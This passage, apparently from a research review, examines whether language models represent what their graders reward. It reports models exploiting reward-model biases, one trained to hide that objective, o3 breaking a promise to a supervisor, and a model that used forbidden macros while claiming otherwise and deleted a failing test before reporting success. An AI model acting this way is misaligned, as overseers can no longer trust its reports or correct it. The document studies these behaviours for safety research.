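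A probe could make that classification even if the model did not represent the feedback. The positive and negative texts differed in how toxic or dangerous they were, so a probe for toxicity could tell them apart. It would work equally well on the models trained to be toxic, because swapping the two labels only reverses the sign of the probe's weights. A useful baseline would be the same probe fitted to each model before training, but the film task used a regression with random weights as its baseline.

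Luke Marks and colleagues also zeroed the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. These features may help a model write positive reviews. But the reward in this task was the sentiment of the words, so the experiment could not distinguish a representation of reward from one of valence.

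### Where reward models and users disagree

To test whether a model represents its grader's score rather than what the user wants or what is true, researchers need replies for which the score differs from one of these. They can find such replies by using biases in reward models. *One Bias After Another* measured several of these biases in five reward models, four of which were near the top of a public leaderboard.

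The length test used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, did so far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the padded correct one.

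All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, even though the hedged one would be less likely to mislead the user.

The sycophancy test described earlier also had a version in which the user suggested the right answer:

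| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Any of these biases could help separate reward from correctness or satisfaction in a test set. But the length bias even changes direction between reward models, so the researcher has to score the test replies with the reward model used to train the chat model being tested.

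The study also tried to remove each bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's activations. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. In a chat model, a direction for "the grader rewards agreement" may be just as hard to separate from correctness.

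*One Bias After Another* did not examine whether chat models learn these biases during training. Even if they do, the biases may be only habits, which require no information about the grader.

### A model built to please reward models

Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model that went beyond habit. They wanted it to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including things for which it had never received a reward. They started from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and did the following:

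1. They invented 52 biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly favour chocolate in recipes and penalise advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to predict the text of generated articles, memos and chat logs that described these biases as real. Many of the documents cited a fictional Oxford study.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example replies and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model.
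4. They tested it on the other five, which they had kept out of the third step.

The model also began exploiting the five held-out biases, such as ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, although no reward had ever encouraged it to. Reading about the biases wasn't enough, because after the second step the model exploited the held-out ones no more than the original Claude did. Exploiting the other 47 biases wasn't enough either, because models that skipped the documents but went through the rest of the training exploited the held-out biases much less.

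A second test used biases that did not appear in training. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like a certain kind of formatting, such as code blocks. The user then asked about a different article. The researchers measured how often the model used that formatting, and compared this with prompts that attributed the same sort of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero for the original Claude and rose as the model learned to exploit the 47 biases. A model that had become more suggestible in general would have followed the other groups' preferences just as often.

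The researchers also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder of about a million features. Some features were most active on the documents about reward-model biases. In 100 chats on general topics, two of these features were also active at 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so the features can't have been responding to a biased reply.

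In a chat about wedding rings where the model needlessly gave the atomic number of gold, one of the two features ranked 18th out of the million. The ranking is based on the feature's total activation over all tokens, including the marker, so it doesn't show that the feature responded to the atomic number.

Steering with features related to the biases strongly affected whether the model wrote biased text, but increasing those features sometimes made such text *less* likely, which Samuel Marks and colleagues could not explain. The features seem to be connected to the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that they represent the fact that reward models score such text highly and make the model act on it.

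### Four teams look for the objective

The model had also learned to hide its objective. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then tried to find out what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd poems to the model's knowledge of reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours before the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
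| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training data the teams received. Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the active features, one of which led them directly to the documents.

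The sparse autoencoder feature may have responded to the topic of AI behaviour and not, as it first seemed, to knowledge the model was hiding. When the researchers later used the same sentence as a search query, with embeddings from a small separate model, one of the documents came up as the 20th closest match. This search used nothing from inside the audited model.

The autoencoder helped where the search failed. It found features related to the biases using the assistant marker alone. It also found them using examples such as a recipe with chocolate, which share little wording with documents about reward models. This is better evidence that the model had connected the facts about reward models with its own replies.

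### Replication and a follow-up test

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of replies, one exploiting many biases and the other few. The model again exploited held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring replies generalised less well.

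This time the sparse autoencoder came from the original Llama, so it had never been trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active both on those documents and where the new model gave a country's population for no reason, recommended films or told people to vote. This suggests that the model's internal representations of these unrelated habits have something in common.

It is less clear what these cases have in common. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry, and sometimes on text about machine learning. It may have taken on a new role during training, or it may still be partly a feature for technical content. The second explanation would fit needless decimals but not film recommendations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether changing the feature changes the behaviour.

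An independent researcher then tested whether the model complies more often with preferences attributed to reward models than with those attributed to other judges. Each prompt stated a new preference, such as one for bullet points or historical figures, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The researcher collected 50 replies for each combination of five preferences, three judges and three questions, for a total of 2,250. The model apparently complied 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

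This is weak evidence against special treatment of reward models. Every condition stated a preference, so the 80% might include many replies that the model would have written anyway. The automatic scoring was also crude, counting a reply as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks. In two of the three conditions, exactly 600 of 750 replies counted as complying, as would happen if four of the five checks always came out positive and the fifth never did. Such scores would hide any difference between the judges.

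The prompts also stated the preference openly, so a helpful model would have a reason to follow it regardless of who held it. In the news-article test on Claude, the user never asked for the favoured formatting. A better follow-up would give the judges conflicting preferences, for instance by saying that reward models rate bullet points highly but readers dislike them.

### What a purpose-built model can show

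Samuel Marks and colleagues showed that a language model can learn facts about its grader from text, connect them with its own replies and apply them to behaviour that earned no reward in training. Because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, they could also check whether their tools found it. This check isn't possible with an ordinary chat model, because there is no known answer to compare with a candidate feature for "the grader likes this".

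The model is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because its training data repeatedly stated the biases in plain English and later training rewarded it for using them. Its training to hide the objective was also artificial. An ordinary chat model's scores are used only to make small changes to its weights, and nobody tells it why a reply scored well. Any information it has about the grader may be spread over many weak associations instead of one feature that can be traced to a training document.

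Researchers therefore can't reliably estimate from these experiments how many commercial models represent what their graders reward. To do that, they need a test that works on a model whose objective they didn't choose.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed a test of whether a model represents what its grader rewards. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. They should behave differently if they come to believe that the grader rewards something else.

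Changing only the model's belief about its grader isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. If a model learns that its grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that EU law favoured comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using comprehensions.

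They therefore taught each model two opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another learned the reverse. For each preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, company memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the copies to predict this text. The documents described what each party likes but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies couldn't just imitate an example.

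Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe a prompt saying that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, or might recognise the prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

The result is the difference between the two copies, measured in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the other party prefers them), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

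A positive gap means the model favours what the grader rewards. Measuring the gap in log-odds keeps a change visible when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 60% is a gap of 0.41, while a rise from 98% to 99% is a gap of 0.70.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

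Across four versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, the gap in favour of the grader grew as the run went on. This held on average over 14 sets of coding tasks, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two of those other parties opposed each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The gap in favour of the grader grew clearly on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

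The most striking results come from a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model promises a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, but needs the tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from these rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
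|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this did not create the behaviour. Most of the gap between the two copies comes from the other copy, which largely stopped breaking promises after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

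These results show that information about the grader can control what a model does, but they come from a single run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model, such as vigji's on Olmo 3, might mean only that the method failed.

Nearly all the tasks also involved code. The researchers suggest that a model could rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A large gap on Python problems would not rule this out.

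### Adding a probe to the test

The test measures behaviour, so it can't show how the model internally represents what the grader rewards. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote out what it remembered about the grader before acting. Such a model might have no running estimate of the grader's approval and instead recall a fact about the grader when it faces a choice.

A probe could help distinguish these possibilities. Copy A's grader prefers comprehensions and its users prefer loops, while copy B's grader and users have the opposite preferences. A researcher could have both copies read the same two working programs, one with a comprehension and one with a loop. Because both copies read the same text and both programs work, neither tone nor correctness can explain a difference between the copies.

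| What the feature tracks | A reads comprehension | A reads loop | B reads comprehension | B reads loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's approval | High | Low | Low | High |
| Users' approval | Low | High | High | Low |
| Correctness | High | High | High | High |
| Compact code | High | Low | High | Low |

The extra training may shift all the readings in one copy, so the comparison should start by subtracting the loop reading from the comprehension reading within each copy. Suppose the readings in copy A are 1.4 for the comprehension and 0.6 for the loop, a difference of 0.8. In copy B they are 1.9 and 2.5, a difference of −0.6. Half the gap between these differences, (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7, measures the effect of the belief about the grader. Their average, (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1, measures the effect of the coding style.

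To avoid fitting the probe to one style, the researcher could train it on copies of the model that had learned preferences about quotation marks and error handling, then test it on a preference about comprehensions. If the probe still worked, it would have to be relying on something the three preferences share.

The probe might still detect which program the copy itself would write, because a model that follows its grader also tends to write what the grader rewards. Adding an instruction such as "use a loop" could separate the copy's own output from its grader's preference. Both copies would then write a loop, but only copy B's grader would reward it. If the feature still differed between the copies, the researcher could steer it while the copies were free to choose a style and see whether they stopped favouring the rewarded one.

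The same design would work for chat. The documents could say that the grader rewards replies ending in a question and that users find such endings irritating, or the reverse. This would directly test whether a feature tracks what the grader rewards or what users like.

### Unspoken thoughts about being graded

Anthropic has looked for information about graders in models that nobody had trained to believe anything false. One of its tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), consists of two language models trained together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The pair scores well when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals (Anthropic, *Natural Language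 Autoencoders*).

Unlike a probe's output, a verbaliser's description could include a grader even if no one was looking for one. But the verbaliser is trained on how accurately a second network can rebuild the activations from its description, not on whether the description is true. If the second network needs only the words "test" and "file", the verbaliser can add an invented story about a suspicious grader without making the reconstruction worse. The descriptions "read as plausible interpretations" and become more informative during training, according to the paper's abstract, but they can still be wrong.

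Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases from training. In one, the model used macros, which the task forbade, and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. The verbaliser's descriptions at that line mentioned misleading a checker, but the model's own text did not. In the other, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and they included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

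In the second case, the prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so a representation of the grader might reflect that text. The sparse autoencoder had features for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature, and still tends to trust the verbaliser's descriptions because they appeared on so many tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because one verbaliser could make the same mistake on many similar tokens. Anthropic also did not test whether these representations affected what the model wrote.

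In an example from the system card that is closer to everyday chat, a simulated user seemed to be considering suicide, and the model gently mentioned a crisis line. Its written reasoning treated the user as a person in distress. But before the model replied, the verbaliser described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric", and the conversation was in fact a test. This example suggests that a model can represent a user's distress and a possible grader at the same time, so a probe for how such a conversation is going could detect either.

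Steering provides some causal evidence that information about being watched influences a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions for being tested or monitored in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests. Steering with random directions had smaller effects or none that were statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model represents what its grader rewards, because the suppressed directions only represent whether someone is checking.

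Højmark and colleagues summarise similar findings from later Anthropic system cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on. Steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

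Of these readings, the Fable 5 result comes closest to showing that a model uses information about its grader to earn reward. But a representation of the grader doesn't have to include an estimate of the score. It could be equally active before a reply that will get full marks and one that will get none. A researcher could test this by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring replies to the same prompt and checking whether the representation changes with the score or only indicates that the reply will be scored.

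## Tying the feature to the reward by changing the training

A feature in a finished model could closely follow the grader's score even if training on the reward had no effect on it. The base model might already have had the feature, or the model might have learned it while imitating example replies. To find out, researchers need a second model with a different training history. They can compare saved versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, train copies of it on different rewards, or prevent a copy from using the feature during training.

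### Comparing saved versions

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the same sparse autoencoder features across 13 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from GRPO training. It measured how much each feature's average activation changed between the start and the end. The changes were gradual, strongest near the model's output and concentrated in about ten features. The features whose activation increased most responded to things like arithmetic operators, the edges of maths blocks, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. These have more to do with how a solution is laid out than with whether it is succeeding.

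However, a feature's average activation can stay the same even as the feature comes to track success. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a feature is active on half of each before training, but on all the right answers and none of the wrong ones afterwards. Its average hasn't changed, but it now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A researcher looking for such a signal should run every checkpoint on the same text and compare the feature's activations on successes and failures at each one. A dictionary that stays fixed throughout training also has no entry for features that first appear during training.

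*Crosscoders* avoid that last problem by learning one dictionary for two models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used this method and found that reinforcement learning added few features and kept most of the original ones, while supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) added many and dropped others.

Studies of behaviour support the same conclusion. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a question, but the base models often catch up when both get many. For example, a base model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors alone often matched the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on maths.

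If reward training mostly strengthens what a model already has, it could well reuse an existing estimate of success. But none of these comparisons tested for such an estimate. A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model's habits, confidence and writing style all change during the same training run.

### A maze made of emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) set the reward themselves because they wanted one with no emotional associations. If a developer rewards a model for writing insecure code and the model then starts behaving badly elsewhere, the cause could be the reward or the model's existing association between insecure code and bad behaviour. The welfare-axis paper mentioned earlier, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, is the conference version of *How's it going?*.

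Han and colleagues built a maze from emoji of office supplies. Reaching a ruler ("Gold") earns a positive reward, reaching a rolodex ("Mold") earns a negative one, and receipts ("Path") are neutral floor. The model sees the maze as text and moves in one of the four compass directions.

After training, they recorded the model's activations on moves that led to each kind of tile and averaged them. They then calculated a reward vector and a punishment vector:

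v_Gold = a_Gold − mean(a_Mold, a_Path)

v_Mold = a_Mold − mean(a_Gold, a_Path)

Here a_Gold is the average for moves that led to a ruler, and the other terms are defined the same way. The two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

Part of this comes from the formula, in which the ruler and rolodex averages each appear with a plus sign in one vector and a minus sign in the other. The vectors therefore tend to oppose each other even if the model doesn't represent rulers and rolodexes as opposites. If the three averages are equally far apart, the cosine between the vectors is −0.5, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The cosine reaches −1 only when the Path average lies on the line between the other two.

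In a stricter check, Han and colleagues subtracted only the Path average from each of the others. If the three averages were equally far apart, the two resulting vectors would have a cosine of +0.5, so any opposition would have to come from the activations. The vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

### Steering with the maze vectors

Han and colleagues next tried the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express less confidence and refuse harmless requests. It also made them backtrack to a degree the researchers call pathological, abandoning one line of reasoning after another. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

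The punishment vector directly raises the likelihood of tokens for failure and impossibility, so the word-likelihood explanation of steering could account for some of this. A model that becomes more likely to write "impossible" will sound less confident and refuse more.

That explanation doesn't apply to the readings taken without steering. On maths problems and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, activations lay further along the reward vector for correct answers and further along the punishment vector for wrong ones. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis carries some information about correctness beyond how sure the model is. The vectors also separated positive from negative emotion concepts, so the axis is still close to valence, which is the hardest rival explanation to rule out.

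Han and colleagues interpret the axis as *functional welfare*, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Swap which emoji earns the reward | The model already had a better opinion of rulers than of rolodexes |
| Use a different reinforcement learning algorithm | The result comes from one way of updating the weights |
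| Use other model families and sizes | The result is a quirk of one model |
| Use models with and without instruction tuning | The axis depends on training as an assistant |
| Train all the weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA) | The add-on forces changes into a few directions |
| Extract vectors from a model with no maze training | The emoji or the maze layout produces the vectors without any reward |
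| Replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning | The effects require a reward |
| Apply the trained vectors to a model with no maze training | Maze training created the axis |

The results held under the first five controls. The emoji swap is the most important of these because it reverses the reward while keeping the maze the same. If the vectors had tracked the emojis instead of the reward, the swap would have reversed their relation to the reward.

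Vectors extracted before maze training barely separated positive from negative emotions, while those extracted afterwards separated them clearly. The maze alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

Han and colleagues then applied the vectors from the trained model to a copy that had not been trained on the maze. Steering had the same kinds of effect on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal, and the axis still tracked correct answers. Similar effects appeared in base models. However, the copy's readings on the axis did not distinguish good moves in the maze from bad ones.

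They conclude from this that training recruits an axis the model already had. This axis affects the model's confidence and persistence, and maze training teaches the model to place ruler moves at one end and rolodex moves at the other. This explains well why the vectors work in a copy of the model that had no maze training. If training had built a new direction, adding it to that copy should have had little more effect than adding a random one.

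### An independent run of the maze training

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) repeated the maze training twice on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and applied Han and colleagues' extraction to the saved checkpoints. Before training, the cosine between the two vectors averaged +0.155 across layers, and the lowest value in any layer was −0.573, close to the −0.5 of an equilateral triangle. The run that used Han and colleagues' released settings reproduced the opposition they reported. So the two directions become nearly opposite through training, although the underlying axis may not depend on it.

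The same study tested whether the difference between the good and bad vectors carried over when the outcome of a move was announced differently. In the trained model, the difference kept 75% of its excess signal at the last token of the prompt, compared with 22% before training. At the token where the model chose its move, the difference didn't carry over before or after training, so testing only that token would have shown no effect of training.

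Interventions are hard to compare across checkpoints. Injecting a valence direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves before training and 1.0% afterwards. Training may have weakened the direction's influence, but the drop could also have occurred because the trained model's move probabilities were much closer to 0 or 1, where the same push in log-odds changes them far less than it would near 50%. At six times the natural strength, the injection changed 7.0% of the trained model's moves, compared with 2.7% for a random direction, so the valence direction still had some specific influence.

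### What the maze leaves open

Most of the effects persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. A model that learns by imitating good routes never receives a reward, so reward isn't necessary for recruiting the axis. Both kinds of training teach the model to move toward rulers and avoid rolodexes. The axis may therefore track success at whatever the model has learned to do, which would fit the idea that welfare is relative to goals. It may also track something less interesting, such as whether the model would have chosen the move just made.

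The vectors come from moves that lead to one tile, and Han also did not know whether routes with a higher total reward would have higher readings on the axis, though they probably would. A maze in which the only way to several rulers crosses a rolodex could help test this. On the step towards the rolodex, a feature for the value of the whole route should have a high reading, while a feature for how good the next tile is should have a low one. A feature for moves the model would choose would also have a high reading, so to tell it apart from a feature for value, the researcher would need some routes that the model wrongly avoids.

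Other evidence about evaluative features is consistent with reward playing a small role. The slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, suggest that the preference features Gilg and colleagues studied come more from how models represent personas than from reinforcement learning. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* lists a second study with maze training, in which steering made a model less likely to deny having inner states. This is another effect outside the maze, but it too could have come from either reward or imitation.

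A maze also differs greatly from a chat. The maze's tiles are visible in the prompt, so the model can see what each move led to, whereas a chat model has to infer from the conversation whether its reply will do well. The maze has no user who might be pleased by a move that gets no reward, but in a chat the user and the grader may disagree about a reply.

### Rewarding an arbitrary word

The closest experiment in an ordinary assistant setting is in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026). Jiang and colleagues started with a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and a user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games. The researchers ran them through Qwen3-8B and looked at the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule. They took the average activations after the word or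 mark that satisfied the rule and subtracted the average activations before it.

The resulting axis separated "before" from "after" with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 new rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a feature that tracks position could also score well. The tests on other tasks are more persuasive. On questions from AIME, a maths competition, readings along the axis just before the model assessed its own answer separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering upwards along the axis reduced backtracking, and steering downwards increased it.

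They then used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a different arbitrary term, such as "accordion" or "bolt cutter", from a list. To test a copy, they placed each option in the assistant's reply and checked which one had the highest reading on the axis, which they had fixed beforehand.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copy picks the preferred term | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred term has the highest reading | 21% | 36.2% |
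| Avoided term has the lowest reading (ten other copies) | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The reading rose for 44 of the 50 terms, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If training were equally likely to raise or lower it, 44 or more rises would occur about once in 60 million tries. Few studies in this field have trained so many copies.

The main competing explanation is that the axis responds to how expected a word is in the model's own reply, since DPO made each preferred term far more probable. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on ten copies with the term in the user's message, the share with the highest reading hardly changed (19.3% before, 20.2% after). They take this as a sign that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course, but the axis could also be responding to words the assistant was likely to write.

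They also found that after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K or on the science questions of ARC, the axis gave higher readings to correct answers from the same benchmark, including answers to questions the model had not trained on. The readings did not rise for MATH500, which was not part of the training. This training used no reward, so imitation alone can raise the reading.

One finding is harder to explain by likelihood. When Jiang and colleagues told copies to use the preferred term in the names of functions and variables, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did under upward steering. Control words had no effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments. The change in the reading may therefore affect how confidently the model works. This finding doesn't show that the change needs a reward, because the study has no copies that learned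 the same word preferences by imitation.

### The missing experiment for chat

A chat version could combine Jiang and colleagues' arbitrary preferences with Han and colleagues' range of training methods. The trait that earns the reward should be unrelated to tone, correctness or what users want, such as the choice between "for instance" and "for example". Each prompt would ask for an explanation with an example, so that most replies contain one of the two phrases.

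The researcher would start from one base model, fine-tune it briefly on ordinary replies so that it can hold a conversation, and copy it into four arms:

| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| Reward | GRPO, with 1 for replies that use only "for instance" and 0 for the rest |
| Reverse | GRPO, with 1 for replies that use only "for example" and 0 for the rest |
| Random | GRPO, with 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin |
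| Imitation | Fine-tuning on replies written by models from the reward arm, with no scores |

Imitation training should stop when a copy uses "for instance" about as often as the models in the reward arm do. Otherwise, a difference between the two arms might only mean that the models in one arm learned the habit better.

The random arm shows what reinforcement learning does to the model when the score carries no information. Training may still change the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that random rewards greatly improved the maths scores of Qwen-Math models but not of several other families. One proposed explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also investigated, is that Qwen-Math had seen the test questions during pretraining. Another is *clipping*, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one batch of replies can move the policy.

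Clipping limits updates based on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the reply. With a limit of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once the ratio reaches 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio reaches 0.8. Without clipping, random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, because the advantage is unrelated to the reply, but clipping can create a net push. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), random rewards with equal limits on both sides made the output of models from three families less varied.

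A simple remedy is to make only one update per batch of replies and then collect new ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that if the model being updated is exactly the one that wrote the replies, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Individual runs will still drift, but not in a shared direction.

Before training begins, the researcher would need to choose the probe's direction, layer and token on the starting model, check the probe on the eight-cell test set, and publish these choices with the planned analysis. Someone who searches for a direction after training will almost certainly find one that separates the arms, because the models in different arms write different phrases.

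Every copy then reads the same few hundred conversations in two versions, identical except for the phrase. The probe reads the last token of the reply, well after the phrase, so that it doesn't simply detect the word "instance". The score for a training run is:

D = (average reading with "for instance" − average reading with "for example") − the same difference in the starting model

Subtracting the starting model's difference removes any preference that existed before training. If the starting model's readings are 1.2 and 1.1 and a trained copy's are 1.9 and 1.3, then D = (1.9 − 1.3) − (1.2 − 1.1) = 0.5.

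| D in reward arm | Reverse | Random | Imitation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Near 0 | Near 0 | Learning from scores changed what the feature responds to, and imitating the same replies did not |
| Positive | Negative | Near 0 | Positive | Learning to write the phrase is enough, with or without a reward |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Near 0 | Reinforcement learning shifted the reading regardless of what it rewarded |
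| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | The reward did not reach this feature, or the feature moved |

Given the evidence from the maze and from Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning, the second row looks the most likely. It would mean the feature follows the model's own habits or goals, so calling it a reward feature would be misleading.

Even the result in the first row wouldn't prove that the model estimates its score. Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring replies less likely and high-scoring ones more likely, while imitation only provides replies to copy, so the difference could come from having failures to learn from. Another arm of the experiment could give a reward of 1 for "for instance", 0.5 for "for example" and 0 for "such as". An estimate of reward should put "for example" in the middle, while a feature that only separates the model's habit from everything else would treat "for example"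 and "such as" alike. But the model may also write "for example" slightly more often than "such as", so the researcher would have to take their probabilities into account.

A row of zeros could be misleading, because training can rotate a feature away from the direction the probe measures. To check for this, the researcher could test whether the old probe still separates correct from incorrect answers in each copy as well as it did at the start. This is a greater concern with imitation, because supervised fine-tuning added and dropped many features in the crosscoder study. Narrow training can also leave strong traces of its subject in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into every arm removes most of this effect and makes the experiment more like real chat training.

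### Why training runs are the sample

Comparing one copy from the reward arm with one from the reverse arm can establish only that those two copies differ. Two copies trained on the same reward would differ as well, because they sample different replies and learn from them. Suppose a researcher tests one copy from each arm on 1,000 conversations and finds that D differs by 0.4. If readings vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so variation between conversations is very unlikely to explain the gap. But if D varies between copies trained on the same reward with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.42, and a gap of 0.4 is unremarkable however many conversations the researcher tests.

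Repeated training runs can produce surprisingly different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small Qwen model 60 times with GRPO, using the same prompts in the same order and letting the model choose its own rewards from 0 to 9. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10", and others drifted into strings of hyphenated words. A model that sets its own reward can amplify small chance differences, so a fixed reward should produce less variety, but finding out how much less requires repeating the run.

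A permutation test takes the run as its unit. With three runs in the reward arm and three in the reverse arm, there are six values of D. If it made no difference which phrase earned the reward, any three of the six would have been equally likely to come from the reward arm. The number of ways to choose them is:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

With three runs per arm, the strongest possible result is that all three reward runs have a higher D than all three reverse runs. Only one of the 20 arrangements gives this result, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, however large the effect is.

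| Runs per arm | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

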